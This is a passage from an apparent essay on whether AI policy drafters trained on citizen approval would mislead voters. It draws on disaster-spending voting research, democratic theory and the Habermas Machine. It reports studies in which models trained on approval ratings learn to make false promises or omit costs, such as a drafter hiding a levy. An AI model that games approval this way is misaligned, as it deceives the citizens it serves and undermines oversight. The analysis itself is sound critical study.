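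### Disaster relief and prevention

Healy and Malhotra studied how voters respond to spending much like the river town's. Across the 3,141 US counties, they compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each county on disaster relief, such as compensation for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood protection. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national changes from one election to the next.

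Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, and each extra vote took about $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even though each dollar prevented an estimated $7.37 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

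The $15 is an average for projects that the government chose to fund, so an additional project might be worth less. It also depends on assuming a 4% interest rate and a 6% annual loss in the protection's value. But preparedness, which won no votes, would have been a good investment even with a much lower return.

Despite the paper's title, its tests don't support the simplest kind of short-sightedness, since spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over the three years before it. Voters responded to relief paid directly to individuals, but not detectably to collective relief such as clearing debris. Because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, the data can't show whether voters undervalue prevention or prefer money paid directly to them.

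Later research offers a different explanation for opposition to preparedness spending. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in *Political Behavior* that attributes it to missing information or misconceptions about the advantages of preparedness over relief, rather than to lack of experience with disasters. This suggests that a council is more likely to gain support by informing residents than by waiting for them to learn from the next flood.

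A vote for president is also a crude measure of a person's views on levees. When Californians voted directly on flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% approved a $4.1 billion bond. Healy and Malhotra suspect that such interest fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. Some of the fall is probably because the question changed from two priorities to one.

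### What the AI experiments add

The evidence about politicians comes from real voters with real money at stake, which most of the AI experiments lack. Even without research on language models, this evidence is reason to expect a drafter to favour popular policies and neglect prevention.

In the basic pandering models, however, officials can choose between policies but can't change what voters believe about them. The experiments by Liang, Williams and their colleagues show that training on approval can change what a model tells people, and so what they believe. A drafter could therefore keep an unpopular embankment and stop mentioning the levy. Politicians do this too, but somebody usually has to think of it and risk being caught. Training on scores alone can produce the same omission without anyone at the council intending it.

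AI drafters are also easier to study than politicians. Researchers can train copies of one model on different kinds of feedback and compare the drafts, whereas nobody can rerun a presidency with better-informed voters. So far they have done this mostly with simulated users, and they have left out the opponents and journalists who would examine a real plan.

### Judging after the results

Citizens live with the policies they approve and can vote to repeal them. Experience helped the players in the Democratic AI experiment, who voted only after ten rounds under each rule. Repeal is less useful for a flood plan, because residents can end a levy but can't easily undo an embankment or the debt that paid for it. Their regret also won't affect the drafter unless its operators record it.

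In their shopping task, Liang and colleagues trained one of the two advisers on ratings given after the outcome. The method has four steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the adviser and decides whether to buy something.
2. A language model, acting as a simulator, works out the result of that decision, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
3. The customer sees the result and then compares the service with another adviser's.
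4. The adviser trains on these comparisons.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, so an adviser can raise it by making false promises. A rating given after the result depends on what the simulator calculates, which those promises can't change because the simulator doesn't use the conversation as input. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can therefore work even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

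In the test with real shoppers, the researchers also scored how well each purchase turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. People advised by the model trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Those advised by the model trained with hindsight averaged 0.43. In simulations, training with hindsight also improved restaurant recommendations and advice about university courses.

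A flood plan is much harder to rate in hindsight than a purchase. The shoppers had a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, whereas residents disagree about how much protection is worth paying for. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold in stages over a long time.

Their argument about simulator errors is also weaker for a drafter that chooses the policy as well as the words. The drafter can't improve a policy's forecast by describing it persuasively, but it can propose policies that the simulator overrates. If the simulator omits the upkeep of floodgates, training will favour plans with many floodgates.

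Waiting for real results could even make the drafter worse. After four years, each household would have paid £600, and there is about a 92% chance that the town would not have had the flood the embankment was built to stop. Many residents would rate the plan a waste of money, and a drafter trained on those ratings would learn to avoid prevention, much as presidents have little electoral reason to fund it. A simulation could instead show residents a range of possible twenty-year histories, about a third of them with a serious flood. Their ratings would then depend on the engineers' estimates of flood risk, which most residents cannot check.

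## Whether citizen approval can be mistaken about a policy

In most of the experiments on deception, researchers could check people's approval against an answer key. A flood-defence plan has no such key, and this suggests an argument for rejecting the analogy altogether:

1. A text can flatter or mislead people only if something other than their approval settles how good it is.
2. In a democracy, citizens' acceptance is part of what makes a policy right.
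3. Therefore nothing else settles how good a policy is, and the findings about language models do not carry over to policy drafters.

The first premise is true of undeserved praise, because praise for a plan is excessive only if the plan is worse than the praise implies. It is false of learned deception, which depends on false beliefs, because a belief can be false regardless of what makes a policy right. For example, a resident who votes for the draft that omits the levy may assume she will pay nothing, when the council's accounts are enough to show that she will pay £150 a year.

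The second premise is too weak to support the conclusion. If acceptance is only part of what makes a policy right, approval can still be judged against the other part. The conclusion follows only if acceptance alone makes a policy right, regardless of how residents came to accept it. Political philosophers disagree about how much acceptance contributes to making a policy right, and their answers imply different accounts of what counts as a misleading draft.

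### If a fair vote is all that matters

Pure proceduralists hold that a decision is legitimate because a fair procedure produced it, whatever its merits. In the simplest version, that procedure is majority rule, which gives every citizen equal power. The draft that omits the levy preserves that equality if everyone reads the same text, because it misleads all residents equally and each still has one vote. A pure proceduralist would have more reason to object to a chatbot that mentioned the levy only to sceptical residents, since it would leave the others less able to use their votes.

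In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the political philosopher David Estlund objects that nothing is fairer than tossing a coin. If fairness were all that mattered, the council could decide on the embankment that way and save the cost of a vote. Defenders of fair procedures can reply that voting, unlike a coin, tends to select what most people think best. This is a good reply, but it makes the levy relevant again, because residents who haven't heard of the levy haven't compared the plan, at its real price, with the alternatives. Their votes therefore don't show that they think the plan is best.

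Other proceduralists require that citizens have a fair chance to argue with each other before the vote. By that standard, omitting the levy makes the procedure itself faulty, because people who would have opposed the levy didn't know there was anything to argue about. Estlund asks why the discussion should matter. If it matters only for fairness, the town could hold its debate and then toss a coin between the options that still had supporters. If it matters because better arguments tend to win, then "better" already refers to a standard outside the procedure.

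Estlund doubts that any theorist has really defended the pure view. He does accuse Jürgen Habermas of "political nihilism", but Trejo-Mathys argues in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law* that the charge rests on a misunderstanding. The objection to the analogy therefore depends on a position that few people, if any, hold.

### Decisions that bind even when they are wrong

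In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) explains his position, epistemic proceduralism, by comparing democracy with a jury trial. After a proper trial, a jailer must not free a prisoner he believes is innocent. The verdict binds him, within limits, even if it is wrong, but it would not bind him if trials had no tendency to convict the guilty and spare the innocent. Estlund thinks democratic laws likewise have authority because they come from a procedure that does better than chance, and does best among the procedures that all reasonable citizens could accept. To anyone who claims power because they know more, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He rejects rule by experts because reasonable citizens can disagree about who the experts are.

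On this view, residents might have to pay the levy even though the draft misled them. A single misleading draft is like a trial in which a lawyer hid a document. A drafter trained to win acceptance is more like a prosecution service that hides documents whenever doing so wins convictions, which threatens the reliability that gives all verdicts their authority.

A small loss of judgment among voters could do a lot of damage. Estlund points out that a majority can be right on most decisions even if the average voter is wrong on most, provided voters do better on some decisions than on others. Suppose 5,000 residents vote independently on many yes-or-no plans. On 60% of the plans, each resident has a 55% chance of being right, and on the rest a 30% chance. The majority is then almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so the town gets about 60% of its decisions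 right, although the average resident is right only 45% of the time.

Suppose the drafter's omissions reduce residents' chance of being right from 55% to 45% on one plan in five. The average resident is still right 43% of the time, but the town gets only 40% of its decisions right and would do better by flipping a coin. Estlund doubts that real votes meet the conditions this kind of calculation requires, such as independence between voters, so the change in a real town would be less abrupt.

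### Reasons that the council could give in public

In Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government*, the ideal voter judges what serves everyone's common interests instead of voting for whatever suits her own circle. These must be interests that people would be ready to admit openly in debate. The ideal also requires open and unforced dialogue, which rules out a system where each person forms a judgment privately and then votes. Pettit says elsewhere that government by plebiscite would be "wholly inimical to the cause of deliberation". Residents who each read a draft at home and vote on it fall short of this ideal even if the draft is candid.

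By Pettit's standard, a draft is misleading if it wins votes for a policy by concealing considerations that people would raise in open debate. The council could defend the embankment, and probably the levy, to the whole town, but it could not defend omitting any mention of the levy on the grounds that more people would have voted no.

This fault in the draft is separate from any fault in the policy. Both original flood drafts lead to the same works and levy, and the candid one would have passed with 52%. The policy may well serve the common interest, although some of the 70% approval for the other draft comes from ignorance. By contrast, a draft for an embankment that floods one street to save the rest might disclose everything and win 70% approval from well-informed residents, yet the policy would serve the majority's interest at the expense of thirty households. So for Pettit, even informed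 approval can be mistaken.

### What residents would accept if they knew

Informed-preference theorists judge a decision by what people would choose if they understood it. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), defined a person's interest as what she would choose with the fullest attainable understanding of the results of that choice and of its main alternatives. The philosopher Joshua Cohen applies a similar test to a whole community. As Estlund quotes him, a democratic outcome is legitimate if and only if equals would agree to it after reasoning freely about the alternatives.

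Estlund points out that Cohen's test is independent of any actual vote, although it consists entirely of citizens' agreement. This is the best answer to the objection. Even if acceptance makes a policy right, residents' actual acceptance can be mistaken, because they might not have accepted the policy if they had known about the levy.

A resident wanted a plan that was worth its price to her. She approved this one without knowing the price and withdrew her support when she learned it. Under this standard, her approval was mistaken by her own criterion, and no expert had to decide what flood protection should be worth to her. Her neighbour would gladly pay £150 a year. He still approves of the plan after learning the price, so the standard doesn't count his approval as a mistake, whatever the engineers think of the embankment.

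But not every change of mind corrects a mistake. Suppose residents learn that the contractor comes from a rival town, and support falls by 15 points. Many of them might say on reflection that this shouldn't have affected their vote. Relevant information therefore has to include only facts that residents would, on reflection, want to count as reasons. Courts address a similar problem when they keep prejudicial evidence from a jury.

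Some residents prefer to trust the council and vote without reading the plan, which can be sensible if they are busy. But they trust that the council has left out nothing important to them, so hiding the levy makes their approval defective too.

The standard can discredit approval that residents gave, but it can't substitute for their vote when they withhold approval. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of residents would accept the levy if they understood the flood risk, but only 45% accept it now. The council can keep explaining the risk, but it can't build the embankment based on the prediction alone. An expert who claims to know what informed residents would want still has no authority to decide for them.

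### When no wording is neutral

A deeper problem is that people with the same facts may choose differently depending on how the options are worded, so there may be no single answer to what informed people would choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise would save no one. Of those asked, 72% chose the certain option. When another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

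An information sheet for the river town could accurately give the levy as £150 a year, 41p a day or £3,000 over twenty years, and the risk of a flood as one in fifty each year or one in three over the same twenty years. The wording of a question can also steer people. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández cites a question used to develop the Habermas Machine, which asked whether to "further increase taxes for corporations". He notes that "further" can imply that taxes have already gone up significantly.

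The council could handle this by using several sheets that both supporters and opponents consider fair, and reporting the range of results. Then

support that depends on missing facts = at least acceptance on reading − highest informed acceptance on any fair sheet

Suppose informed acceptance of the deferring draft, which hides the town's borrowing, ranges from 33% to 43%, depending on the sheet. On reading the draft, 61% accepted it, so at least 18 points of net support depended on missing facts, whichever sheet is best. If another plan's informed acceptance ranged from 46% to 55%, the council couldn't say whether an informed majority supported it. The informed-preference standard gives no clear answer in such cases, but it can still be useful in others.

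James Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) found that framing effects shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when people saw opposing frames or talked to others who had seen a different one. A sheet with both sides' wording is therefore a better guide than one that tries to use neutral wording.

The political theorist Lisa Disch goes further in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), arguing that representatives help to create the preferences and groups they speak for. Residents of the hill might not think of themselves as a group with a shared interest until a draft proposes to charge them for protecting the riverside, so there would be no earlier "hill opinion" for the draft to follow or distort. Disch blames the expectation that representatives should respond to preferences people already hold, whereas researchers who find that preferences depend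 on context often worry that voters are incompetent.

Disch still distinguishes better influence from worse. She would judge a system of representation by its reflexivity, roughly its capacity to invite objections and respond to them. Her argument seriously challenges any claim that a survey can discover what residents really wanted all along, but it doesn't justify the draft that omits the levy. Framing can change how large £150 seems, or who feels entitled to complain about it, but residents still owe the money. Hiding the levy also prevents the objections that Disch wants the system to invite.

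### Facts and values in the same draft

The experiments are a better guide to some sentences in a draft than to others.

| Claim in the flood plan | What settles it | How a drafter could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each household will pay £150 a year | The council's accounts | Giving a lower figure, or none, to win votes |
| The chance of a flood is one in fifty each year | Engineers' evidence, with some uncertainty | Adjusting the figure to match what residents believe |
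| The levy is affordable | Household budgets, and a judgment about what people should have to give up | Using the judgment to hide what the budgets show |
| Households on the hill should pay too | Residents' views of fairness, subject to the rights of the minority | Presenting the choice as a technical necessity |

The analogy with language models holds for the first two claims because residents can be wrong about them. On the last claim, the drafter's job is to follow citizens. If most residents think the hill should pay, a draft that charges the hill reflects their view, and an engineer who disagrees has no special authority to call it an error. The claim about affordability combines both kinds, so a careful drafter would split it in two.

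A thought experiment by Estlund supports this division. You have 1,000 cards, each with a moral claim on which you have no strong opinion, and good evidence that 999 of the claims are true. You draw one that says physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund suggests that it may make sense to believe the card is almost certainly right and still not adopt its judgment as your own, because the claim doesn't yet seem right to you. The same attitude would make little sense for a factual claim. If a drafter's flood forecasts had been right 999 times in 1,000, residents should accept the next one, but the same record on questions of fairness would not oblige them to let it decide who pays. Some readers will find Estlund's attitude to the card inconsistent.

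Facts and values are harder to separate when a drafter chooses which facts to include. No plan can mention everything, and which facts matter depends on what residents care about. If they care about the herons that nest on the riverbank, the draft should include the plan's effect on herons. The drafter therefore has to consider residents' values when choosing facts, but it must report those facts accurately even if residents wish they were different.

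A single vote on a whole draft mixes questions of value with questions of fact. Operators could ask residents separately how much protection they want and who should pay, train the drafter on those answers, and take the figures from engineers. The drafter would then get no reward for changing a figure, though it could still gain by presenting a value choice favourably.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

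Another criticism would apply even to a drafter that got every fact right. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but warns that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and its implicit idea of rationality. Zaghouani summarizes Volpe's central worry as a conflict with communicative autonomy, which people lose if they can't contest how the system represents their views.

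Palomo Hernández develops a similar criticism in more detail. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote twice and ranked statements twice, always alone, and never had to justify their views to each other or answer each other's reasons. In his account, the system takes people's preferences as given and searches for a text that satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to prefer. He reads Habermas as asking people to be open to agreement, though they may end up disagreeing, and argues that disagreement counts as failure for the machine.

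The designers, Tessler and colleagues, set out their position at a workshop in April 2025, before Volpe's article appeared, so they answer him only indirectly. They describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticize, revise or reject, and say the system isn't meant to produce binding policies. They add that common ground can include a clear account of a disagreement, such as a statement that the group agrees on one point but not another. Keeping participants apart frees them from social pressure. In surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt pushed towards a view.

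This is a good answer to the charge that the machine can't represent disagreement, since a group might unanimously endorse an accurate description of its own division. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about how people form their views, because feeling influential is itself a kind of approval and doesn't show that anyone examined the other side's reasons. The original paper, Tessler's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, also describes the system's goal as "maximizing group approval ratings", which gives no separate credit for recording a dispute.

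A policy drafter is less able to describe a disagreement without settling it, because people on the hill either pay the levy or don't. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that values conflict and can never be fully reconciled. In the essay's account, democracy "institutionalizes losing" because the losers keep their standing and can try again. A drafter could respect this in a flood plan by stating that many people on the hill oppose the levy, giving their reasons and explaining why the plan charges them anyway. But this passage might remind other readers of good reasons to vote no, and a drafter scored on acceptance would then learn to leave it out.

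### When the drafter shapes what people contest

A resident can act as one of Pettit's editors only if she knows what the plan does, finds it objectionable and has somewhere to take her complaint. A drafter that hides the levy keeps her from knowing about it until the first bill arrives. Its influence on what she finds objectionable could last much longer. If every draft for ten years presents levies as a technical matter for engineers, residents may read the price and not think to question it.

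Zaghouani proposes formal rights of challenge for deliberation run with AI. Each participant could challenge three clauses per round, and people from under-represented groups could challenge more, for instance

number of challenges = 3 + 2 × (1 − p)

where p is the group's share of representation. A group with 10% would get 4.8 challenges per person, or about five. The system would also trace each clause to the contributions behind it, partly by removing a contribution and checking how the clause changes. These rules would help a resident whose words the drafter had twisted.

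They would do less about the missing levy, because nobody can challenge a clause that isn't there. Zaghouani's scheme does lower a draft's score for ignoring objections that participants have marked as important. Each adds

penalty = importance × (1 − similarity to the closest clause)

If an objection to the levy has an importance of 1 and the closest clause in the draft has a similarity of 0.2 to it, the objection adds a penalty of 0.8. But if no resident has heard of the levy, nobody has objected, so the penalty is zero.

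Being able to contest a policy therefore protects citizens only if they get some of their facts, and some of their ideas about what matters, from people other than the drafter. A council could test this by giving one random group of residents only the drafter's text and another group the engineers' list and opponents' comments as well. It would then ask both groups what they wanted to challenge. If the second group raised subjects the first had not thought of, the first group's silence on those subjects would not be evidence of consent.

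Residents also need some control over which subjects come up. According to Palomo Hernández, a language model generated the questions for the Habermas Machine experiments from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed questions likely to provoke offensive or extreme replies. He argues that this conflicts with Dahl's requirement that the members of a democratic association control its agenda. The river town could meet that requirement by letting residents force a vote by petition on a plan the drafter had never proposed, such as the upstream reservoir.
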